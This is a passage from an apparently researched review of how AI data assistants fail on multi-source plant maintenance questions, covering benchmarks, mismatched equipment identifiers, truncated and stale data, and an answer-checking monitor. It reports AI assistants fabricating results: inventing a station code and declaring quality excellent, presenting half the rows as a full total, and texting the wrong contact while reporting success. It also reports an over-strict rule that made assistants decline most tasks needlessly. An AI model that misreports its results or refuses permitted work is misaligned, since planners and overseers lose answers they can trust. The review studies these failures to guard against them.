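The most common failure, at 57%, was a sound plan carried out badly. In one run, the assistant wrote a text search for "MALE" that also matched "FEMALE", so it recorded the wrong sex for some patients. In another 31% of failures, the plan couldn't have produced the right answer. For example, an assistant averaged the average ratings of books when it should have averaged the individual ratings. In a plant, the same mistake would give a pump with ten vibration readings as much weight as one with ten thousand.

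Only 11% of the wrong answers came from choosing the wrong data, such as looking for a book's language in the wrong column.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A researcher who checked 30 of the runs agreed fully with GPT-5's classification of 20. A second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 42% of the errors to faulty plans, 44% to faulty implementation and 13% to the wrong data. It therefore isn't clear whether faulty plans or faulty implementation was more common, but the wrong data was a minor cause in both models' classifications.

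Free-form text caused particular trouble. In 84% of the questions, the assistant has to extract a value from prose, and the assistants nearly always wrote a fixed search pattern to do so. Fixed patterns fail when people express the same thing in many ways. The patent data contain dates such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the three assistants answered any patent question correctly in the main test. Technicians' notes in a maintenance system may vary just as much.

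*Evals for Data Agents*, hamel.dev's guide to testing these assistants, also notes that they often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it.

### Why the two tests point to different problems

Choosing the right data looks like a major obstacle in DSABench and a minor one in the Data Agent Benchmark, mainly because the Data Agent Benchmark gives the assistant more help at the start. In DSABench, the assistant has to pick an average of three databases from a catalog of 66, most of them plausible distractors. In the Data Agent Benchmark, it is already connected to the two to six databases in the relevant dataset. In the main test, it also gets a description of their contents and hints about the problems in the data.

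Connecting an assistant to the relevant databases probably helps it more than describing them does. When Ma and colleagues removed the descriptions and hints but still gave the assistants access to only the relevant databases, accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. The assistants made three to nine more tool calls per question to learn what the databases contained.

Hints could even mislead the assistant. On one question, it found the correct answer, then read a warning about damaged identifiers that applied only to other questions, and replaced its answer with a wrong one.

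Ma and colleagues had no separate error category for failing to match an item across databases. If an assistant opened both book databases but linked the wrong records, it would have chosen the right data, so the failure would probably count as a faulty plan or faulty implementation. A low rate of "wrong data" errors therefore doesn't mean that matching was easy.

Finding the right sources adds difficulty when the catalog is large, but across the tests, most of the other work remains once an assistant has found them. In one DSABench setup, about two-thirds of the tasks with the right databases and structure still failed because at least one query was wrong.

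A single plant with five permanently connected systems is closer in this respect to the Data Agent Benchmark, while a company with hundreds of databases across many sites is closer to DSABench. Some companies have far larger collections. Ma and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI assistant that covers 70,000 datasets.

### A much higher score with preparation

In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) reported in September that a system from their company, permute.ai, scored 94.67% on a version of the Data Agent Benchmark, surpassing the previous published high of 57%. The system answered correctly in 258 of 270 attempts and ranked first among 40 entries when they submitted it. The benchmark's reference assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51%.

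These scores are for an earlier version of the test, which has 54 questions on 12 datasets, according to the leaderboard page, EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark*. The earlier version seems somewhat easier, since GPT-5.5 averages about 63% on the same 12 datasets in the newer test and 57% on all 17. That difference is far too small to explain a score of almost 95%.

Torres and Mills attribute the improvement to work done before the assistant starts answering a question. Their system learns in advance which parts of different databases play the same role. For example, it might learn that `buyer_id` in one department's records and `customer_id` in another's both identify customers. When a question arrives, the system selects the relevant columns, records and links and passes them to the assistant, which checks the matches and does the calculation.

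This is strong evidence that current models can answer multi-source questions. It also suggests that a plant could benefit from working out once how its systems correspond, so that the assistant doesn't have to do it for every question. But the benchmark's questions are public, so developers can tune a system to them. In the competition based on AssetOpsBench, the leader on the public tasks did much worse on hidden ones. A plant shouldn't expect 95% on its own questions without first testing the system on them.

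### Does the design of the assistant help?

*FDABench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 2,007 tasks that combine databases with documents, web pages and other material. In 63% of the tasks that require a written report, a query to one source has to include the output of another.

The table shows the share of multiple-choice tasks that each design answered correctly.

| Design | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
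|---|---|---|
| Plan every step first | 45.7% | 18.4% |
| Choose each tool call along the way | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| Check results and retry | 36.1% | 24.0% |
| Divide the work among several agents | 56.6% | 26.5% |

Planning first worked better than checking and retrying on easy tasks but worse on hard ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the fixed plan, which has no way to recover. The same weakness seems to have hurt plan-first assistants on AssetOpsBench, though the results on easy tasks suggest that it may matter little or not at all on simple questions. Checking and retrying took an average of about 11 minutes on a hard task, compared with under four for planning first.

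Even the best design failed on almost three-quarters of the hard tasks. The design that chose each tool call along the way had the most reliable calls. About 66% of them ran successfully on both easy and hard tasks, but the design's accuracy fell from 35% to 19% as the tasks got harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that assistants struggle more with choosing tools and interpreting the results than with running the calls.

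The Data Agent Benchmark provides some evidence against working in small steps. GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the three assistants tested, typically wrote one large program that inspected the databases, queried them and combined the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the work into many small commands, cost almost 50% more and scored nine points lower. The two assistants also ran in different harnesses, so their working styles may not explain these differences.

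### What carries over to a plant

None of these three benchmarks uses plant data. DSABench has databases on films, hockey and university courses. The Data Agent Benchmark covers subjects such as book reviews, patents and government contracts, and one of FDABench's tasks is about liquor sales in Iowa. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore poor predictors of how often an assistant would answer a maintenance planner's questions correctly.

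A planner's assistant also has to find, match, order, pass on and combine data. If the database cut off a result after the first hundred rows, the missing data would likewise affect every later step. Finding sources may be easier in a plant, because engineers can connect a handful of known systems in advance. Extracting facts from technicians' notes may be about as hard as extraction was in the Data Agent Benchmark.

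Timing also makes these questions harder, and these tests barely cover it. To find out whether a pump's vibration rose after a repair, an assistant has to line up sensor readings taken every few seconds with a work order that someone may have closed a day late. Live data can also change between two queries. For example, an assistant might find no open repair order for a pump at 10:00, then check the stock of bearings at 10:03. If a technician opens an order and then takes the last bearing between those checks, the assistant would report that the pump has no open order and that no bearings are in stock, though the two were never true at the same time.

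Mismatched identifiers are probably the problem in these benchmarks that applies most directly to a plant. AssetOpsBench, the broad test most like a real plant, measures this problem poorly because its main data cover only six machines, so an assistant has few to confuse.

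## How does a wrong equipment name produce a wrong answer?

A wrong equipment name often produces a wrong answer without an error message. If the assistant queries an equipment code that doesn't exist, the database usually returns no rows, and the assistant may report that nothing is wrong. If the code belongs to a different machine, the assistant gets real data about the wrong machine. A list of permitted codes can rule out invented ones, but it does little to stop the assistant from choosing a real code for the wrong machine.

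### Why one sensor has three names

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives the example of a temperature sensor on a soldering line for circuit boards. The sensor has a different name in each of three systems. Chethan works at Siemens Digital Industries Software, which makes software for factories.

| Where the name appears | Name | What it tells the people who use it |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers' records | TT-4201 | This is temperature transmitter number 4201 |
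| The program of the line's controller | %IW64 | The reading arrives at input address 64 |
| The factory's MES | ReflowZone4 | The reading describes the fourth heating zone |

Each name suits its purpose, but the three teams have no shared list, so nothing in the data shows that the names refer to the same sensor. If someone asks whether the station is running within its limits, the assistant might find the current temperature under TT-4201 but not connect it to the limits, which the MES stores under ReflowZone4.

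Technicians' notes add more equipment names. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a month of maintenance records from a rice-processing plant, where notes mention machines such as "Hodi Elevator" and "Elev1&2" without an equipment code. One elevator had three orders that month, for a bearing, a sprocket and general maintenance, and nothing linked them as a recurring problem. A search by equipment code would miss records like these.

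Unique codes are often impossible to guess. Many industrial machines publish their data through a standard called OPC UA, which gives every value its own identifier. In an example from *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), a variable named "temperature" has the identifier `ns=4;i=12`. A model can't work out the identifier from the name, so it has to get it from another source or make one up.

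### The station with the excellent record

While developing an assistant for a simulated factory, Chethan saw a model, Qwen3-32B, make up a station code. The request was "Show me non-conformance trends for the bonding station". A non-conformance is a part or process that fails to meet its specification. The model had access to the right data, but the tool needed a station code and accepted any text. The model wrote BOND-1, but the real code was S4, because the bonding station was the fourth of six on the line.

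The database searched for records with the station code BOND-1 and found none. The query was well formed, so the database returned no error message. The model took the empty result to mean that the station had no failures, and it reported that quality there was excellent. In fact, the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

The response also mentioned overheating during adhesive curing and included a chart of failure modes. The result was empty, so the model presumably drew these details from its general knowledge of bonding. They would have made the answer look well researched.

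The database returns the same empty result whether a station has no defects or doesn't exist. Looking up the station in the equipment list first would distinguish the two cases, because a nonexistent station such as BOND-1 isn't on the list.

A wrong answer of zero is most convincing when the question is about problems such as defects, alarms or overdue inspections, because a reader can easily believe that a station had none. An answer of zero parts produced would look odd on a working line.

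### Seventy-two ordinary questions

To measure how often this happens, Chethan simulated 30 days of operation at a warehouse and five factories (aerospace, drugs, car parts, electronics and drinks). Each site had the same 12 tools, for tasks such as ranking defects, tracing materials and comparing suppliers. Chethan wrote one question for each tool at each site, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?"

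Qwen3-32B answered all 72 questions both when it could enter any text as an identifier and when it could choose only from the site's valid codes.

| Outcome | Any text allowed | Valid codes only |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 31 (43%) | 0 |
| Empty result | 27 (38%) | 0 |
| Correct result | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

*Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026), a companion paper about the same experiment, classifies 18 of the 31 invented identifiers as plausible synonyms, such as `Bonding-Station` for S4. Nine were generic factory names, such as `Line-1`, and four imitated the site's own codes. In one case the model wrote `BOND-VOID-002` where the real code was `BND-VOID-001`, a difference that a busy engineer could easily overlook.

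Even the 14 correct results don't show that the model could find the right code. Eleven came from tools that didn't need an identifier. In the other three, the model reused a code from a site discussed earlier in the same conversation, and that code happened to be valid at the new site too.

### The 27 empty results

Chethan's table and text are inconsistent about how the 27 empty results relate to the 31 invented identifiers. The table lists them separately, and its three outcomes cover all 72 questions only if they don't overlap. But according to the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results and the other four caused database errors. In that case, the 31 invented identifiers and 14 correct results account for only 45 questions, and the other 27 have no reported outcome.

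The companion paper contains the same contradiction. It defines an empty result as one from a query without an invented identifier, then attributes all 27 empty results to invented identifiers. If the 27 are separate from the 31 and also came from invented identifiers, the model invented an identifier in 58 of 72 calls, or 81%.

Missing data probably do not explain the empty results, because the same questions about the same sites returned no empty results when the model had to use valid codes. The 43% figure may therefore be too low. The number of correct results is more dependable, and it was only 14 out of 72 questions when the model could enter any text.

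### Resolve, contextualize, annotate

Chethan's remedy starts with a file for each site that lists its stations, products, suppliers and failure codes, and how they relate. The software around the model uses this file in three operations.

- *Resolve* compares each identifier in a tool call with the file. If the identifier isn't there, the software blocks the query and returns the valid ones.
- *Contextualize* retrieves what the file records about a valid identifier, such as the defects that can occur at that station and the certification it requires.
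- *Annotate* attaches this context to the result, along with the version of the file, so that a reader can check which definitions the software used.

In the bonding case, the model would call a tool such as `get_station_performance` with the value BOND-1. The software would find no such station and return an error listing S1 through S6. The model would then repeat the call with S4, and the result would include the defects.

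This works only if the model can identify what each code stands for. Given only the six codes, it would have a one-in-six chance of picking the one for the bonding station. In the experiment, the permitted codes came with context from the file.

Context also matters because sites use the same code for different stations. S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace factory but the tablet-pressing station in the drug factory. Every call in a conversation must therefore use the same version of the file. On another platform, Chethan noticed that agents working together could use different versions of the station list and could call one place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area".

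### How much does the experiment prove?

The 0% rate of invented identifiers follows from the design. If the software blocks every code that isn't on the list, no invented code can reach the database, whichever model a site uses. The 72 correct results are more informative, because the model also had to choose the right code from the list.

A plain list of permitted values, which most software for tool calls already supports, might have worked almost as well. Chethan concedes that such a list would probably remove most of the errors. The experiment tested the list and the added context together, so it can't show how much the context contributed. Chethan expects the context to help mainly with interpreting the data, but judged this informally, without a panel of engineers.

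The comparison was also with the weakest possible alternative. In the free-text condition, the model had no list of valid codes, so it couldn't tell from the question that the bonding station was S4. Chethan considers this realistic, but many assistants can look up names before they run a query. The sensor agent in AssetOpsBench, for example, can list a site's machines and sensors. Chethan didn't test such a lookup, or worked examples that contained valid codes.

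The sites were small too. Five had six stations and the drinks factory had 14, while a real plant can have thousands of machines. Chethan states that models choose just as accurately from longer lists, but gives no measurements. The experiment used one model and ran each question once. A stronger model might invent fewer codes, but it still couldn't know an arbitrary code it had never seen.

Someone also has to write the file, which took Chethan four to eight hours for a simulated site, plus one to three days of research into the industry. At an old plant with undocumented names, staff would first have to find out what all the codes refer to, which Chethan describes as a different and often harder project.

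The file can also be wrong or out of date. When Chethan switched the software from the aerospace factory to the drug factory, it kept the old list and rejected three valid failure codes. A rejection like this is visible, but an earlier programming error was harder to notice. It filed one station's quality data under another station, so anyone who asked about either would have received a plausible answer, and checking the code would not have revealed the error.

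### A valid code for the wrong machine

If the model had entered S3, the riveting station, when the user asked about bonding, the query would still have run because S3 is on the list. The user would have received accurate figures about riveting, presented as figures about bonding, with no empty result to raise suspicion.

The best evidence of how easily this can happen comes from *FacProcessTwin* (2026), in which Pulse, Kang and colleagues built software that reads a plant's process documents and links each production step to live measurements. They tested it on 16 production processes from an Australian food manufacturer, using two OPC UA servers with a total of 19 tags, each a single live value such as a temperature.

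In 20 cases, two tags could fit the same step. Sterilization, for example, had two temperature readings, and only one came from the tube where the food has to stay hot enough to be safe. A version of the software that couldn't ask for help chose the wrong tag in 15 of the 20 cases, even though every tag existed. A version that asked an operator made no wrong choices.

Getting 15 out of 20 wrong is worse than tossing a coin. There were only 19 tags, so some of the 20 cases must involve the same tag in different processes, and one repeated mistake may explain many of the errors. The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the software left all 20 decisions to the operator. Pulse and colleagues counted each of these as an avoided error and did not study how operators would cope with the questions in daily use.

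Asking helps only if the software detects an ambiguity. The cooker server covered two cookers, and the documents didn't specify which one each process used. The software linked the cooking step to both without asking, which created 32 unnecessary links. It had checked whether each tag fitted the step, and a temperature from either cooker does. An assistant that relied on these links could report the temperature of a cooker that wasn't making the product. Pulse and colleagues suggest using production records to identify the right cooker, since an MES can show which one a batch went through.

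### When should the assistant ask?

Office assistants make the same kind of error. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 tasks such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when several people had that name. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking, they chose the wrong person, document or event in 24–26% of runs.

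The errors were concentrated in two kinds of task. In one, the right choice depended on time, such as which of several launch meetings to move. In the other, the request fitted several items equally well, so any action counted as a mistake, and models that couldn't ask which one was meant had to fail. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on how many of these tasks the researchers included.

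They then tried a stricter rule. The assistant scores how well each candidate fits the request, and acts only if the best score exceeds a threshold and beats the next-best score by a set margin. If two pumps scored 0.90 and 0.88, both would be strong matches, but the gap might be too small to justify choosing one. Instead of exact scores, the experiment used written instructions to compare the candidates.

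This rule eliminated actions on the wrong target, but the share of completed tasks fell from about 74% to 32%. Under a stricter version that also required the assistant to record its evidence, the share was 26%. Much of the caution was unnecessary, since under the original rule the assistant declined to act in about 68% of runs, but only about 8% of runs involved a request with no single right target.

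A refusal ended the task in this test. A real user could answer a clarifying question and let the assistant continue, so the loss would probably be smaller, but users may tire of being asked. For low-risk requests that only read data, Suresh Babu and Indukuri suggest showing several candidates instead. If "the feed pump" could mean either of two machines, the assistant could give the readings for both, with each pump's code and location.

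### Matching names across a large plant

To avoid guessing, an assistant needs a reliable record of which names refer to the same item. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends a registry that gives each item one main identifier and translates it into the code each source uses. The assistant identifies the main identifier before it queries anything. If several items fit the user's words, it shows them and waits for the user to choose. For the soldering line, the registry would link TT-4201, %IW64 and ReflowZone4. It would also help with mismatched keys like those in the Data Agent Benchmark.

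Building such a registry by hand is slow. In July 2026, Prosys OPC's *Master's Thesis Recap* reported that matching a system's old variable names to a standard OPC UA model can take weeks or months. Tuomas Kauppinen, who works for the company, built a prototype to speed this up. For an old name such as `rateActual`, the prototype searches for standard names with similar meanings, and a language model picks one or rejects them all.

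Worked examples, which greatly improved accuracy in AssetOpsBench, helped the language model match many more names automatically here, but also made it more likely to accept a doubtful match. Kauppinen's recap gives no error rates, so the size of this trade-off is unclear. Kauppinen also notes that if the standard model contains overlapping definitions, people struggle to choose between them too, so a better language model won't solve that problem.

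Raj's system relies mainly on rules and tries the most reliable clue first. A known location code receives a confidence of 0.98. A nickname receives 0.85 if the note also mentions the right area of the plant, 0.80 if it doesn't, and 0.50 if it could still refer to several machines. An approximate spelling match receives 0.45. Technicians review the least certain entries first. These values are settings in the software, not measured success rates. Raj tested the system on 400 simulated work orders for 18 machines.

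Equipment should be easier to identify if it is described in a standard digital format such as the Asset Administration Shell. According to *Industrial Semantics-Aware Digital Twins* (2026), each element in this format has a unique identifier and can refer to a shared vocabulary such as ECLASS. A search can then find every pump on a shop floor, even if manufacturers use different words for "pump". But the vocabulary identifies only the type of equipment. Two identical cookers would have the same entry, so the entry can't show which one a user means.

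Marques, Medeiros and Marques (2026) report that an assistant searching such descriptions answered 109 of 120 questions correctly (90.83%). This score doesn't separate answers about the wrong machine from other errors.

*Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models for Querying* (Hočevar and Kenda, 2024) describes an older test with more machines. Hočevar and Kenda converted descriptions of 1,000 machines in a mock factory into a knowledge graph, and a version of GPT-4 answered 96 of 100 counting questions correctly. However, the questions gave the names of the machine models, so the test didn't show whether the assistant could handle nicknames or three codes for one sensor.

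No study from 2026 seems to have measured how often an assistant chooses the wrong machine in a real plant with thousands of machines. The closest evidence comes from the food manufacturer's 19 tags, and even there the software linked the cooking step to a cooker that the process didn't use and didn't detect the error.

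## What happens when data are missing, cut short or out of date?

Missing data can make an answer too short or too long, depending on which list is incomplete, and assistants often fail to notice. In a November 2026 test, assistants that received partial data marked as a success stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system refused access. Assistants can also miss old readings, because a value that stopped updating last night looks the same as one from a minute ago unless its status comes with it.

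### The same fault in two lists

In the pump question, fourteen pumps had a vibration alarm. Six of those have an open repair order, and five of the other eight have a bearing in stock, so the full answer is five pumps. If the historian returns alarms for only ten of the fourteen, the other four can't appear in the answer. Every pump on the planner's list will still belong there, but the list may omit up to four of the five.

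Suppose the alarm list is complete, but the maintenance system returns only four of the six open orders. The assistant then treats two pumps under repair as available and adds each one that has a bearing in stock to its list. The planner gets a list of five to seven pumps, up to two of which are already under repair. If the maintenance system returns no orders, the assistant could wrongly add all six pumps under repair.

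Missing rows can remove answers when a condition must hold ("had an alarm") and add answers when a condition must not hold ("has an open repair order"). Let A be the pumps with an alarm, S those with a bearing in stock and R those with an open repair order. The answer is (A ∩ S) \ R, the pumps in both A and S but not in R. Losing rows from A or S can only shrink this set, and losing rows from R can only enlarge it. If A and R both lose rows, the answer can contain the right number of pumps but include some wrong ones.

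A default limit on the number of values returned can cut a list of readings short. AVEVA, which makes the PI historian, documents a request that returns at most 1,000 values unless the caller sets another maximum. A pump sensor that stores one value every ten seconds reaches that limit in under three hours, so a request for 30 days of readings would return about 0.4% of them. AVEVA specifies that in another of its programming interfaces, a request running forward in time keeps the earliest values and drops the latest. With a limit of 1,000, an assistant could receive only about the first three hours of the 30 days and present them as the pump's current condition.

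Sites can add their own limits. AVEVA's *Restrictions on number of items per call* describes a setting that prevents "unnecessarily large returns". This is sensible, but the model's input needs to show when a limit has removed data. Limits are especially awkward for alarm logs because they count alarms, not pumps. With a limit of 1,000 alarms, one pump with a loose sensor could trigger 900 and leave room for only 100 from all the others.

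### Nine faults, 2,100 runs

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University broke the tools of four assistants to see how they would respond. They wrote 30 tasks that used real files, small databases and a local web server. Each task needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task, and offered another way to reach the right answer if one call failed.

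In each faulted run, the software made a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Retrying cleared timeouts, network errors and database locks half the time, but the other six faults persisted. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then compared each final answer with the known correct one. The judge counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data were unavailable.

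| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, reported as a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
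| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, the tool returned only half the rows, and the assistant reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000. The correct figure was 48,750. When their requests were refused, assistants rarely found the right answer, but they usually showed the user that there was a problem.

Fabrication rates also differed between models. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 26% of its runs, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19% each, and DeepSeek-V4 in about 6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a model fails. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27% of its runs with partial data. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

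Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Their figures support this, but the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variation must come from other things, such as the task and chance.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger of partial data. The fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the call returned a single row that the software couldn't shorten. If every fabricated answer came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

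In another comparison, the same call failed at the same point and only the reply differed. Assistants fabricated in 35% of runs when the reply was a misleading partial result, 20% when it was a valid but empty result, and 16% when it was an explicit refusal. The gap between partial data and refusal was small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a refusal.

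### Why partial data get through

When faults persisted, assistants fabricated less often after repeated failed attempts, even though they had fewer steps left. Those that repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs and failed honestly in 82%. Those that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 21%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the failure mechanism "silent ingestion". The assistant accepts faulty data the first time it receives them and bases its answer on them, without trying again or mentioning a problem. When the data were partial or malformed, assistants called the tool again at most once in 554 of 609 runs. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Repeated calls probably wouldn't have helped much in this test, because the tool returned the same faulty data every time.

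When the model did not reason in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17% to 26% across all faults, and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The researchers' explanation is that written reasoning gives the model a chance to detect results that look incomplete.

Instructing the assistant to report unavailable data and never invent a value helped only when it could detect the problem. The instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, but with partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

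### A monitor that checks the answer

The team then added a monitor built on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the assistant a correction, for example when it keeps repeating a call that can't succeed. Before the assistant submits its final answer, the monitor also applies up to four checks:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool's output.
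2. If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the assistant to restate its result and then checks that.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the code recalculates the figure from the retrieved rows and rejects a mismatch. This happens before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. In the remaining cases, a language model judges whether the assistant has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

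The assistant can revise a rejected answer once, so a correct answer that the monitor rejects by mistake isn't necessarily lost. An early version of the monitor just asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the team moved most of the checking into code.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The benefit was uneven, as Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often but gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers. The step-by-step review added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

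The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error message triggered it. Its checks also compare the answer only with the data the tools returned. If the maintenance system returns four of the six repair orders, a wrong answer of seven pumps will pass, because all seven identifiers appear in the tools' output. Recalculating from the same incomplete list gives seven again. The monitor would need information from outside the list, such as a separate count of open orders, to detect the gap.

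### Where the warning gets lost

AVEVA documents its limits, but a model that queries the historian may never see that documentation. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, September 2026) examines where such information disappears. It defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns something inadequate for the task, with no warning to the model or the user.

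The audit covered 15 biology databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI assistants. Data pass from each database through its API, the interface it offers to other software, and then through a wrapper, a program that turns the API into a tool the model can call. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and 11 to the database itself or the model's interpretation. They could not tell where the other three arose. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

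The researchers tested likely problems that another model had found by searching the documentation, so the 91 failures don't mean that tools fail silently 46% of the time. They warn that the proportions aren't representative. The split between stages may also be skewed, because mismatches between two sets of documentation are easier to find this way than a model's misreadings.

A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. With a European register of clinical trials, the model misjudged whether it had all the results because they were spread over several pages. A tool for the US trials register returned "success" with an empty list but left out the website's notice that nobody had posted any results. Similarly, an empty reply from a plant's inspection records can mean that an inspector found no defects or that nobody has entered the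 inspection yet.

The assistant generally told the user when a login failed or an API was unavailable, but it often didn't mention that a limit might have shortened the results. In a plant, data pass through a similar chain, from the historian through its API and an MCP server to the model. If the developer writes the server to return the rows without the field that shows there are more, the warning never reaches the model.

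### Filling the gap with something else

Sometimes the assistant notices that something is missing and substitutes something similar. Roig (2025) read 900 records of assistants at work for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* In some, DeepSeek V3.1 found that the company in a question wasn't in the database and used figures for one with a similar name. In others, it dropped the company condition and gave the figure for all companies.

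A short hint raised DeepSeek V3.1's average score on these tasks from 52.9% to 87.5%. The hint was to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. That was the right answer in this test, but the same hint could do harm in a plant, where a pump may be missing from the alarm log only because its sensor is disconnected. If a pump is missing from the log, the assistant should report that it found no data for it.

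*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an assistant to text the last person who had messaged them. The assistant requested ten messages, and the tool returned a notice that it could retrieve only recent history. The assistant then texted the first person in the user's contacts and reported success. It could have requested fewer messages or explained the problem to the user.

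Seven models averaged 2.8 out of 5 for handling limits of this kind and 3.7 for handling complete system failures. An LLM judge gave these scores in a consumer-assistant setting, so they don't show how often models would fail in an industrial plant. They are consistent with the Carnegie Mellon result that partial obstacles are harder for models to handle than complete ones.

### What a historian doesn't store

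A historian can return every row it has and still give a misleading picture, because it doesn't store every reading. AVEVA explains that in the PI system, the software that collects readings ignores changes inside a set band. The archive then discards readings that are close enough to what the slope of the data predicts. According to AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin*, a reasonable starting tolerance for many instruments is 1–2% of their measuring range.

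Storing fewer readings while a value is steady saves space and loses little if the software that reads the data allows for it. An assistant that simply averages the stored rows ignores the time between them. Suppose a bearing stays at 60 °C for 23 hours, and the historian stores four readings. The temperature then fluctuates around 90 °C for an hour, and the historian stores 20. The average of the 24 rows is 85 °C, but the average over the day is about 61 °C. The assistant could alarm the planner for no reason, even with correct arithmetic.

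Long gaps are also ambiguous. AVEVA recommends eight hours as the maximum time between stored values. After that, the archive stores the next reading that arrives, even if the value hasn't changed. But it doesn't check whether a sensor has stopped sending readings or create values to fill the gap.

GE's *Determining Expected Value* gives the example of a tank that fills and then holds a steady level. While the level is steady, the collecting software sends nothing, so the archive contains no readings for that period. If a user asks for interpolated values, which are estimates between stored readings, the historian extends the last level as a flat line. GE recommends this method for compressed data, and it is right for a tank that has stopped filling, but the line could look the same if the level sensor had failed without reporting an error.

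The data format can distinguish measurements from estimates. *UAHAUpdateStatusCode*, from the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, lists separate codes for raw values, interpolated values and values calculated from an incomplete interval. A tool that passes only the time and the number to the model drops this distinction.

Stored history can also change after the event. If a reading arrives with an earlier timestamp than the latest reading, AVEVA treats it as out of order and queues it for the archive without compressing it. A sensor that loses its connection overnight and sends its backlog in the morning could change the answer to a question about that night. If one planner asked at 6:00 and another at 9:00, they might get different answers, even though each answer matched the archive at the time.

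### Is the latest value still current?

Under the OPC UA standard, a value can come with two times and a status. The source time normally shows when the value or its status last changed. The server time shows when the server received the value or last knew it to be accurate. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* describes a device that checks a value every half second and last sent a change three minutes ago. The server keeps updating the server time to show that the value is still current, even though its source time is three minutes old.

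An assistant that judged freshness by the source time would wrongly call this value stale. Relying on the server time is riskier. If the connection fails, the server can keep supplying the last good value, with a status meaning it may be out of date. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, the server time then shows only when the server last checked the connection. The time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available. A tool that returned the number and the server time without the status would make an old reading look new.

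The standard therefore requires software to check at least whether the status is Good, Uncertain or Bad before it uses a value. But a server that doesn't support status information must report Good, so users can't interpret a Good status without knowing whether the server supports it.

### Time zones, clocks and units

Suppose a planner in Germany asks in July about alarms between 22:00 and 6:00 last night, and the assistant leaves the time zone out of its query. According to AVEVA's documentation, its web interface then interprets the times in the server's own zone. On a server set to UTC, two hours behind German summer time, the query would cover midnight to 8:00 local time. It would miss the last two hours of the evening and add two hours of the morning shift, with no error message.

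Clock differences matter most when an answer depends on the order of events. If the historian's clock runs five minutes ahead of the maintenance system's, a vibration alarm from just before a repair may appear to come after it. The assistant could then report that the repair failed. The OPC UA standard recommends that the same physical clock always set a value's source time and that backup sources synchronize their clocks, but these measures don't correct times that technicians type into a maintenance system by hand.

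Units can disappear in the same way as status flags. In the PI system, a raw data point has no unit, and engineers attach one in a separate description of the equipment. An assistant that reads the point directly gets only a number. A vibration reading of 0.3 might mean 0.3 millimeters per second or 0.3 inches per second, which is about 25 times as much. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a database of gene activity, which returned values without their unit, so the model had to guess it.

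### Sources read at different moments

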